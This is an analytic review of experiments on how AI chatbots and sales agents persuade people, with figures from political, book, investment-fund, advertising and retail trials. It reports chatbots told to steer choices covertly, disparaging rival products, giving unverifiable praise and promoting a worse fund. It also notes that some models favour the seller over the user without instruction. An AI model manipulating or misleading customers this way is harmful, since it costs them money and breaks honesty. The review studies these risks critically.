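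Claude's larger lead in deception doesn't necessarily mean that it is better at lying than at informing, because nearly everyone already followed the truthful advice, which left little room for improvement. The result also varies by model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 significantly outperformed the first experiment's human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers.

### Points, standard deviations and odds

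Studies report such results in different units, which can make the same effect sound small or large. In the deceptive condition, the simplest measure is the gap of 10.3 percentage points. A standardized effect divides the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. The standard deviation here is about 29.8 points, so the standardized effect is 10.3/29.8, or 0.35. (Hedges' g, which many reviews use, is the same measure with a small correction for sample size.)

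Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For Claude they are 45.7/54.3, or 0.842, and for humans 35.4/64.6, or 0.548, so the odds ratio is 0.842/0.548, or 1.54. A headline writer could truthfully report the same result as a difference of 10 percentage points, a third of a standard deviation, or 54% higher odds.

| Persuader's goal | Followed Claude | Followed a human | Gap in points | Standardized effect | Odds ratio |
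|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 | 0.35 | 1.54 |
| Both together | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 | 0.38 | 1.39 |

The gap for both goals together is smaller than the gap for wrong answers when measured in points, but larger when measured in standard deviations, because averages over all ten questions vary less from person to person than averages over five.

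Odds ratios are especially easy to misread. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) cites a debate experiment in which GPT-4, given basic facts about its opponents, had 81.7% higher odds of changing their opinions than human debaters. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to 64.5%, but a shop's 3% conversion rate to only 5.3%.

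### Models compared with people

Reviews that pool many experiments have mostly found AI and people about equally persuasive. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined 121 experiments on AI communicators of all kinds and found them about as persuasive as people overall. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, looked only at language models. Across seven studies, they found a standardized difference in persuasiveness between models and people of 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. But results varied widely between studies. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the literature search ended in May 2025.

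In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repeat the earlier review and found a difference of 0.14 standard deviations in the models' favor. At that size, the average person who heard from a model would be more persuaded than about 56% of those who heard from a human. The estimate is a little unreliable because the earlier review's lead author judged one of the agents' eight studies irrelevant.

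Newer models have a clearer lead over people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with increasingly skilled human persuaders. The models moved listeners 8.2 points further than members of the public did, 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

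The models' lead over debaters seems to come from the volume of text they write. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the models were limited to human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had trained against them. A shop's chatbot has no such limits, but a shopper on a phone may not want to read 300 words about a product.

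### What personalization and training add

Tailoring AI arguments to each individual has so far made them only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each person's initial opinion and reasons for it and, in some versions, their age, gender and politics. Personalization added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. Other results are mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalized donation appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another, and that appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse.

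These experiments may understate how much personal data helps a seller. Even the "unpersonalized" models could read and respond to what each person wrote. The models also had to argue for a fixed position, whereas a shop can choose what to promote to whom, and when.

Training for persuasion can make a model much better at changing opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for selection to help much.

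Training open models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive. Selecting replies by their predicted persuasive effect made the models slightly less accurate. Later experiments on sales training test this problem more directly. A vendor could use the same selection method with ordinary sales logs, which already record each conversation and whether the customer bought.

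### How long the effects last

Much of the persuasive effect fades over time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 contest with human persuaders, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The humans' effect fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable level over the same period.

Some smaller experiments found more lasting changes. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts in moral judgments had not shrunk after two weeks. *Durable attitude change using active processing* found that some effect of talking to a GPT-3.5 chatbot about kidney markets and free trade remained after 18 weeks. The type of belief may affect how long changes last, but small samples also give less reliable estimates.

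A sales agent needs the effect to last only until the customer pays. In the earlier example, praise raised a buyer's valuation of a coat from $65 to $80, and the buyer paid $75. If 40% of that increase remained after a month, the coat would seem worth $71, and the buyer would have reason to regret the purchase.

Repeated exposure can weaken persuasion, at least when people notice that the persuader is misleading them. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over humans began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. Claude lost influence mainly when it argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the rate at which they followed it fell from 73% to 61%. Liu and colleagues found no such drop for human persuaders. People seem to have been learning to distrust Claude, which requires them to know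 enough to recognize when it is wrong. A shopper who knows little about mattresses may therefore never learn to distrust a model that sells them.

There is little evidence over longer periods. Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italians talk to a model once a week for four weeks and found that people mostly kept their initial convictions. However, the chat window offered ready-made replies for challenging the model, which a sales agent is unlikely to provide. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial of relationship advice, found that repeated use had more effect than personalization on how competent, useful and close the AI seemed, but it did not test persuasion.

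Warnings may help people learn to resist AI persuasion faster. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that short warnings cut persuasive effects by 48% in experiments with about 3,200 people.

### From opinions to purchases

Language models can change what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the models and prompts that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. A prompt to use facts was among the best at changing opinions and the worst of eight at getting signatures. The best prompt for getting signatures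 combined facts with emotional appeals, concrete plans for acting and the prospect of regret. An agent optimized for purchases might therefore learn to apply pressure, even though facts are better at changing opinions.

The gains in signatures also came mostly from people who already supported the cause. If shopping works the same way, agents will have the most effect on people already inclined to buy, some of whom would have bought later anyway.

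The result closest to spending comes from the 2026 contest with canvassers, in which people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude raised donations by 21 pence on average, and one with a professional canvasser by about 7 pence. The money was real, but it was a small sum people had just received from the researchers. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

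In all of these studies, the researchers paid people to take part. Participants in the 2025 experiments averaged seven turns when two were enough to earn the fee, so they were not just waiting to be paid. But a shop still has to get visitors to start talking. If only 5% of visitors chatted with an agent, and it raised the purchase rate among them by 10 percentage points, the rate across all visitors would rise by half a point.

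Participants also heard from one persuader at a time, with nobody arguing the other side. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots could move voters in either direction, often by 10 points or more among those who initially opposed the chatbot's position. Rival agents might therefore partly offset each other, though all would still be telling the customer to buy something.

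## Experiments in which AI steers a purchase

In a few experiments, a model promotes a product to people who then choose what to take home or where to put their money. These experiments come closer than the political ones to showing what a sales agent can do.

### The book experiment

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each picked one book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles, averaging $7.40, and expected to receive it for free. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. People who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

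The experiment had five groups of about 400 people each. The first group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The second talked to a chatbot that also put a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. The third group's chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. The fourth group's chatbot had the same instructions, but people saw a warning that it would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label beside each of those products. The fifth group's chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

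| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

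Placement alone had little effect. The share of people who chose a sponsored book using search was statistically indistinguishable from 20%, and moving from search to chat made no significant difference. Instructing the models to persuade added 34 points. If 27% of people would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, persuasion changed the choice of nearly half of the rest. Results did not differ significantly between the five models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

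The experiment probably understates what ordinary search advertising can do, because it promoted books at random, while real advertisers pay to reach people who are likely to want their product. It probably also understates what the chatbot can do, because the chatbot had to sell whatever book the software picked.

### How the models promoted the books

The chatbots' descriptions rarely contained outright falsehoods. Salvi and colleagues classified how the chatbots described each book and compared sponsored books with the rest. In the main persuasion group, demonstrably false praise was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books. Plausible-sounding claims about a book's reception that could not be confirmed from the catalog were 43 points more common, and statements linking a book to the reader's tastes were 65 points more common.

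The chatbots also made the unsponsored books sound worse. They were 55 percentage points more likely to attach caveats to these books than to sponsored ones, and 42 points more likely to describe them in a flat, perfunctory way. They wrote 67 more words on average about sponsored books. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot treated the other books this way. This is only a correlation, since the chatbots chose their tactics during the conversation and may have used more of them on people who were already wavering. But it suggests that checking only an agent's claims about the product it recommends would miss much of the steering.

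Chatbots instructed to hide their attempts to steer the purchase wrote more about the unsponsored books and used fewer caveats. Their success rate fell by about 20 percentage points but was still twice the rate expected by chance.

### Whether people noticed

After choosing, people said whether they had sensed any bias in what the system showed them. Those who said yes named the books they thought it had favored. A person's detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero if they had sensed no bias.

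In the main persuasion group, 22.3% of people reported bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives a score of 17.9%, which is low mainly because most people didn't report bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting. When the chatbot hid its intent, only 14.6% reported bias.

The score may understate awareness in the group shown labels, because someone could notice that a book was sponsored and still reasonably answer that the chatbot wasn't biased.

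People noticed steering much more often in an earlier study, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024). In it, 528 people in the UK talked to GPT-4 about two novels by Haruki Murakami and then said which they would buy. The chatbot promoted one novel to half of them and the other to the rest. About 61% realized that it was trying to influence them. They had good reason to, because the instructions said that it served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. There were also only two books to compare, and participants could earn £2 for a correct answer about the steering.

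Reversing the direction of the steering would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants. Noticing the steering gave people little protection, and the effect was still significant among those who had noticed. The study had no group with a neutral chatbot, but if the steering was equally strong in both directions, each direction changed about 18% of choices. Werner and colleagues also told the chatbot not to lie, so it had to steer people mostly through emphasis. Participants did not actually buy a book.

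### Whether people wanted what they chose

To find out how much people valued their books, Salvi and colleagues offered each participant $1 instead. Most took the dollar, even though the books sell for about $7. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. In a pilot that offered $2, nearly everyone took the money. Participants can't have cared much which book they got, which probably made them easier to steer.

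The lack of a difference could mean that steering did no harm. The catalog came from readers' lists of the best books of recent years, and the chatbot's search tool returned the five closest matches to each request. A book chosen at random from those five may have been nearly as good as the one the reader would have picked.

It could also mean that the persuasion was thorough. The buyer in the coat example would have preferred the $75 before hearing the agent's praise and the coat just afterward. A test given minutes after the sale, as this one was, can't distinguish a good purchase from one the buyer was talked into. People who chatted enjoyed the experience more than people who searched, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it.

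The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. In the persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. Only about a third had kept it initially, so roughly one in seven of them gave it up. Some may have seen the book more soberly, and others may have resented the trick. Resentment probably played some part, because the share also fell by 3 points in the group whose chatbot had described every book neutrally and so hadn't talked anyone into anything.

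There is no evidence on whether people enjoyed the books. After collecting the data, the researchers found that they couldn't deliver eBooks and paid out the retail price instead.

Everyone in the experiment picked exactly one book, so every sponsored choice that persuasion added replaced a choice of another book. The share of people who kept their book is the closest measure of total demand, and neither chat nor persuasion significantly raised it, although the researchers had predicted that chat would. A platform with such a chatbot could charge publishers a lot for promotion without readers wanting any more books than before. The effect is almost entirely business stealing, though an experiment that lets people leave with nothing or buy several books might find some new demand as well.

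### When one product is plainly worse

It is hard to say who made a mistake when choosing a book. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by having people choose between two investment funds, one of which was certain to pay less.

Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that followed the same imaginary stock index. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For either fund:

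final value = (amount invested each period − purchase fee) × (1 − percentage fee) × growth of the index

The growth term is the same for both funds, so only the fees determine which is better, whatever the index does. For someone investing 100 units each period, Fund A leaves 98 × 0.91, or 89.2, after fees, and Fund B leaves 94 × 0.97, or 91.2, so Fund B is better. For someone investing 40 units, Fund A is better, by 34.6 to 33.0. Fund B becomes the better choice above about 67 units, a threshold few people would work out in their heads.

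The researchers instructed the chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, to promote one of the two funds, picked at random. When they simply asked it which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. Other participants got advice from a human who would earn £2.50 if they chose a particular fund.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
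|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by nearly 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29 points when it promoted the worse one. A chatbot that sometimes promoted each fund would have to promote the better one about 55% of the time to match the result without advice. Whether real agents reach that rate depends on how often the product that pays the seller most also suits the buyer.

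The chatbot was clearly more persuasive than ordinary people in both directions. Its advantage over professional advisers is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to a professional. When promoting the worse fund, the professionals did about as well as the chatbot. Even software that is no better than a salesperson can matter, because it can talk to millions of people at little cost. The chatbot usually didn't need a long conversation, and investors most often sent only one message.

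Being good at the task offered little protection from bad advice. Among people who had invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did so when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund. Many of them may have been following a rule of thumb that is easy to argue someone out of, such as picking the lower percentage fee, which happens to be right for larger investments. Good advice helped people who had invested less the most, raising their share of correct choices from 28.1% to 74.4%.

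Investors rated the neutral chatbot only slightly lower when it promoted the worse fund, giving it an average of 3.75 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low ratings could trigger an audit, but a company that watched only its ratings could easily overlook a gap of a third of a point. The small gap is also a reason to be cautious about the book experiment, where the main evidence that steering did people no harm is that they were willing to keep their choice.

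The stakes were tiny, since with average growth, choosing the wrong fund cost someone who invested 100 units per period about 6 pence. People might think harder about their real savings, but higher stakes don't reliably prevent such mistakes. Greubel and colleagues cite research in which insurance agents on commission recommended products strictly worse than the alternatives.

### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

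Chatbots can also promote products to people who aren't shopping. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some got a normal chatbot, some got one that worked advertisements into its answers, and others got one that also put a small "Sponsored" link below those answers. The system guessed each person's interests and personality from the conversation, then promoted a product related to the topic.

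The chatbot inserted advertisements about eight times per conversation, sometimes awkwardly. For example, it added a passage about creating classroom materials in Canva, a design program, to a teacher's cover letter. Across the groups shown advertisements, 67% to 88% of people noticed brands in the answers, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. Some mistook the advertisers' links for the chatbot's sources. With GPT-4o, people rated answers with unlabeled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. Each version of the chatbot had only about 30 users, so these comparisons are rough.

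The study didn't measure purchases, and only seven people clicked on any link in the answers, so its results are better evidence of what people notice and trust than of what they buy. Tang and Shin (2026) add in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that some participants said they had "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot. Someone who relies on a chatbot that heavily may never see a rival product.

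### What labels and warnings did

The usual remedy for hidden advertising is a label, which US rules already require. NIM's *How Sponsored Content Affects Consumer Decisions in AI-Powered Retail* describes another test of labels. In it, 555 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland imagined buying a tablet with help from an AI assistant on a screen in a shop. The assistant recommended one of three tablets, and some people also saw a "sponsored" label on that tablet or another one.

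| What people chose | What they learned | Effect on choices | Effect on awareness or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A book from a large catalog | The chatbot would promote some books, each with a label | 61.2% chose a sponsored book without this and 55.5% with it, not a significant difference | Detection score rose from 17.9% to 35.1% |
| One of two novels | The chatbot served a seller who preferred some books | Unknown, because everyone learned this | 61% noticed steering |
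| One of two funds | A bank might profit from their choice | No significant difference | Satisfaction about the same |
| No purchase, everyday tasks | The answer contained sponsored content | Not measured | About half missed the link, and trust fell |
| One of three tablets | One tablet was sponsored | No direct effect | The assistant seemed less honest, unless it was a talking avatar |

None of these experiments shows a label significantly reducing steering, but they can't rule out a modest benefit. The figures for books are consistent with labels cutting sponsored choices by as much as 12 points or not at all. The group with labels also took part a few weeks after the group without them, which weakens the comparison. In the fund experiment, disclosure could have prevented up to about 9 points of the harm without the researchers detecting it.

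The details a disclosure omits may matter more than whether there is a disclosure at all. Investors in the fund experiment learned that the bank might profit, but not from which fund. They could act on this only by trusting the chatbot less whatever it recommended, which would protect them from bad advice but also lead them to miss good advice, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

A label on the product itself is more useful, but a sales agent, unlike a banner advertisement, can counter the label in conversation. Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbots promoted labeled books as hard as unlabeled ones, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

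Disclosure came closest to working when it made people trust the adviser less. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the label lowered trust and made people less inclined to follow the chatbot's suggestions. In the tablet experiment, people who saw a "sponsored" label thought the assistant was less honest, and people who trusted it less were less likely to follow its advice, but this indirect effect was too weak to change choices overall. NIM also found that the loss of trust disappeared when the assistant was an avatar with a voice, so labels may be least effective on the most engaging agents.

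The debriefing at the end of the book experiment was the only disclosure that clearly changed decisions. In it, people learned exactly which books the chatbot had promoted and what the researchers had been doing. Even those who had seen warnings and labels throughout became less willing to keep their books, so the labels had evidently left out information that mattered. But the debriefing came after the choice, and shops don't want to explain their sales tactics in such detail. Teaching people what to expect might be more practical. Short AI-literacy warnings cut persuasion by about half in the political experiments, but none of these product experiments tested one.

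People may also prefer asking a chatbot about its advertisements to clicking a link. In the study of chatbot advertisements, about 18 participants asked, while only four clicked on the "Sponsored" link. One asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise and reported that it said no. If agents had to answer this question truthfully, people could get the information when they wanted it, though only those who were already suspicious would think to ask.

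### What would differ in a real market

All of these experiments involved cheap, free or imaginary products. In the book experiment, participants also had to promise not to look anything up online. Someone spending $1,000 on a sofa can read reviews, visit a shop or ask a different model, so the effects could be much smaller for expensive purchases. But they could remain large for purchases such as insurance, where research doesn't make the best choice much clearer.

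The models steered people because researchers told them to, and the wording of such instructions matters. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested a shopping agent on simulated customers. A mild commercial instruction had no effect, but the agent did influence choices when explicitly told to ask about the features on which the sponsored product did best. Customers then answer truthfully but never mention what they care about more. Some models, however, need little instruction to favor the company. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested put the company's interests ahead of the user's in many situations. Grok 4.1 Fast, for instance, recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative.

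Each person also used the agent only once. Over months, a shopper could learn to give its advice less weight, as quiz takers began to do when Claude misled them, or could come to rely on it. Paid promotion outside the experiment would also be less random. An advertiser that targets people who will probably like its product should find them easier to persuade and would do them less harm.

Finally, the experiment did not include a competing agent. Investors who heard one chatbot argue for Fund A and another for Fund B might compare the arguments and choose better than they would alone. But in a large shop with its own assistant, the buyer normally hears only that assistant, so no rival can correct it. If the assistant favors a product, it can do so in every conversation, and the effects add up across customers instead of canceling out.

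## Trials in working shops

Shoppers in a working shop spend their own money and are free to buy nothing. Two recent research projects randomly assigned millions of people to shop with or without some form of AI. The results show fairly well how much AI can raise one company's sales, but they provide weaker evidence on whether the extra purchases suited the buyers and very little on where the money came from.

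### Seven deployments on one platform

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven randomized trials that a large cross-border retail platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The researchers had detailed data on customers or products for five of the trials.

| What the AI did | What the other group got | Change in sales | Change in return rate |
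|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before a purchase | A message that no help was available | +16.3% | +2.1%, not significant |
| Interpreted and translated searches | Basic translation | +2.9% | −1.4%, not significant |
| Wrote product descriptions | Human-written descriptions or none | +2.1% | −3.9% |
| Wrote push notifications | Standard messages written by staff | +1.6%, not significant | −11.4% |
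| Rewrote titles for Google ads | The sellers' own titles | −4.5%, not significant | No data |

The company's own analysts evaluated the other two and found that AI translation raised satisfaction with live chat by 5.2%, and that AI raised sellers' success rate in contesting disputed charges by 15%. The second result helps sellers but not necessarily buyers, since a customer who disputes the charge for a parcel that never arrived is worse off if software writes the seller a better defense.

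The chatbot trial comes closest to testing a sales agent. It covered 44,614 customers who had a question about one of the platform's own products. The chatbot raised the share who bought something from 6.0% to 7.4% but did not significantly increase the average order. The other trials found no significant change in order size either, so the AI seems to have worked mainly by getting more customers to buy.

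Telling customers that no help is available might put them off, which would make the chatbot look better than it is. The platform therefore also tried human staff, and a combination in which staff took over questions the AI couldn't resolve. The reported differences imply these results:

| Who answered | Share who bought | Sales per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.0% | $1.69 |
| Human staff | 7.4% | $1.89 |
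| AI | 7.4% | $1.96 |
| AI, then staff if needed | 7.8% | $2.11 |

Human staff achieved about three-quarters of the chatbot's gain in sales, so most of the benefit probably came from customers getting an answer at all. The difference between AI and staff was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with AI producing anything from 6% lower sales than staff to 14% higher. The platform had reserved its limited staff for problems after the sale, and AI made it affordable to answer questions before the sale too.

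Fang and colleagues estimate that four of the deployments together bring in $4.63 to $5.18 per consumer a year. This is revenue, not profit. They extrapolate a long way from short trials and assume that a typical consumer consults the chatbot every two months. About half of the total comes from the search tool. The platform tested it on speakers of Arabic, Japanese and Polish because its old translation had served them badly, so other customers may gain less.

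### Information or persuasion

The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of better information from the effect of more persuasive text. A less cautious press release from Columbia Business School, where two of them work, says that AI consistently made shopping easier.

In the English-language part of the product-description trial, AI text raised sales by 6.5% for products that had fewer than 50 words of description, and had no detectable effect on products that had more. This suggests that the descriptions helped people choose, since polished wording should have raised sales in both groups. The lower return rate also supports this explanation. There is much less evidence for the chatbot, because the platform did not share the conversations.

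People who had spent less on the platform in the previous month responded more strongly to the AI. They may have had more to learn or been easier to sway. They may also be less likely to use a chatbot when it is optional. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 million users of Ctrip, a Chinese travel platform, and found that older people, women and highly engaged existing customers were the most likely to adopt its assistant.

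Two of the five researchers, Fang and Yuan, were consultants to the retail platform during the project, and a third, Kaifu Zhang, was its employee. The other two reported no conflicts of interest. Managers chose which parts of the business to test and favored those they thought most promising, so AI may not produce similar results elsewhere in the company.

### A vendor tests its own agent

Javo is closer to a true outcome-optimized agent, because its training favored replies that had preceded progress toward a sale. But the evidence for it is less independent. Tannenbaum, who ran the trial and wrote the paper, founded and runs the company that sells Javo, and many of the 100 sites came through Tannenbaum's business network. The paper reports no advance registration, outside statistical review or ethics approval.

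The trial ran from May to September 2026. On the 85 sites that take orders or bookings, visitors who were offered Javo brought in 10.0% more revenue on average than visitors who got no agent, plus or minus 4.9 percentage points. The paper subtracts refunds made up to October 30 from revenue, but it appeared in October, so the last refunds may be missing.

Javo asked about the customer's needs before recommending anything in 82% of conversations, about as often as human staff. The general-purpose model GPT-5.2 did so in 61%. Javo also proposed a concrete next step more often than the staff or GPT-5.2. The trial can't show whether sales rose because of better questions, which help buyers, or because of a push to the checkout, which may not.

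Tannenbaum also built a version of Javo without the training examples that teach it to respect a shop's rules and facts, and tested it offline on two benchmarks with simulated customers. It scored slightly higher on sales than the full version, with 7.13 out of 10 compared with 7.01 on one benchmark, and 0.81 compared with 0.79 on the other. The second benchmark, described in *SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), counts a sale when the simulated buyer says something like "yes go ahead," and doesn't measure returns or regret.

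Removing the restraint examples made a much bigger difference on a test of handling customers' requests within a store's policies. The full version passed 73% of the time, while the version without them passed 58%, below the original model's 65% before any sales training. A version trained only to imitate sellers passed 70% of the time. The lower score therefore probably came from the next stage of training, which rewarded progress toward a sale, though it is unclear from the paper whether the imitation-only version had seen the restraint examples.

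A vendor that left out the examples would have seen slightly better sales scores and no sign of the damage. Tannenbaum put only the full version on real sites, so there is no evidence on whether dropping restraint would raise actual sales.

### Checking the Javo figures

The results of the comparison between Javo and GPT-5.2 are hard to reconcile. Only 8% of visitors chatted with either agent, and among them, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher. Yet Javo's revenue per visitor was 16.9% higher across all visitors, including the 92% who never chatted. Those visitors saw the same site, chat button and greeting in both groups, so the people who chatted should account for the whole difference in revenue.

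The planning assumptions in Tannenbaum's paper imply a much smaller gap. Suppose 10,000 visitors are offered GPT-5.2. 800 of them chat with it, and 64 of those 800 buy. Another 156 visitors buy without chatting, for a total of 220 sales. If Javo sells to 21.6% more of the people who chat, it adds 14 sales, or 6.3% of the total. A gap of 16.9% would require about 37 extra sales.

Larger orders could make up the difference. If people who chatted with GPT-5.2 spent as much per order as buyers who didn't chat, Javo's buyers would have to spend 30% more. If GPT-5.2's buyers spent twice as much as buyers who didn't chat, Javo's would have to spend 13% more than GPT-5.2's. If Javo didn't change the size of orders, people who chat would have to spend nearly nine times as much per order as buyers who didn't, and bring in 78% of all revenue.

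8% of visitors could produce the gap, but only if order sizes differed greatly. Tannenbaum planned to report average order values, but the results don't include them. The paper's forecast for the gap was 1% to 4%.

GPT-5.2 also appears to have lowered revenue. Sites earned 1.100 times as much per visitor with Javo as with no agent, and 1.169 times as much with Javo as with GPT-5.2. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.941, so sites would have earned about 6% less with GPT-5.2 than with no agent. The margins of error are just wide enough to allow for no effect.

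A bad chatbot can lose sales, for instance by giving long or confusing answers to people who were ready to buy, but GPT-5.2 had access to each shop's catalog and prices, and instructions from a sales trainer. Tannenbaum could have checked directly whether GPT-5.2 lost sales, because the software had assigned 5.7 million visitors to GPT-5.2 and 2.6 million to no agent, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. If GPT-5.2 did drive buyers away, over a third of Javo's lead comes from sales GPT-5.2 lost rather than sales Javo added.

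The trial was designed to split visitors equally between the two agents, but the reported chat rates imply about 5.60 million visitors for Javo and 5.70 million for GPT-5.2. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 7,000. The difference may have arisen because Tannenbaum excluded some sessions at two sites with faulty records. It is too small to explain the 16.9% gap, but it suggests that something went wrong in assigning or recording visitors.

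The 10.0% gain over no agent is easier to believe. If people who chat account for about 29% of revenue, as in the example, Javo would have to raise their spending by about a third to produce it. That is roughly twice the effect of the retail platform's chatbot, but at the lower end of Javo's margin of error, the two effects would be about the same size. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum writes that the result has yet to be independently reproduced.

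### The cost of AI and human selling

Twenty of the sites already had staff who answered chats. At these sites, 11.26% of people who chatted with Javo bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with staff. The margin of error runs from Javo doing 5% worse than staff to 6% better. Customers gave both almost the same satisfaction score. The comparison covers only people who chose to chat, and an AI may attract different people than a named employee does. Tannenbaum also planned to compare all visitors, but the paper doesn't give the result.

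A conversation with Javo cost $0.06, which was 1.8% of the $3.40 it cost with staff. The $0.06 covers running and monitoring the model but not training, installation or the vendor's profit, so shops probably pay more.

Even at several times that price, AI would make many more sales conversations worthwhile. Suppose that a conversation raises the chance of a purchase by 1.3 percentage points, as the retail platform's chatbot did. At $3.40 per conversation, a seller needs to make about $260 on each extra sale to break even. At $0.06, it needs less than $5. A shop that could pay staff to sell only expensive items, such as sofas, can now use software to sell inexpensive ones, such as socks. AI will therefore probably add sales conversations where there were none before, as well as replace salespeople. Some buyers will get answers they couldn't get before, and others will encounter new attempts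 to persuade them.

### Telling customers that the seller is a bot

Javo's greeting told visitors it was an AI. An older trial suggests this disclosure should have sharply reduced its sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 people to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The people called were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*.

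Chatbots that didn't tell customers they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

Later research found a smaller penalty. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) studied calls offering work to 11,000 truck drivers in China. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a bot made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. The study also found that adding filler words and interjections to the bot's speech could offset this loss. This is slightly worrying, because disclosure is meant to keep people from treating a bot as a person.

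Several differences could explain why Javo matched human staff despite its disclosure. The people in the 2019 trial received a call they hadn't asked for, while Javo's visitors chose to type a question and presumably wanted an answer. Customers may also have become used to AI. Luo and colleagues found that people with previous experience of AI reacted less badly. The technology has also improved since the 2019 bot, which made highly structured calls, so any customer who expected it to handle an unusual question badly may well have been right.

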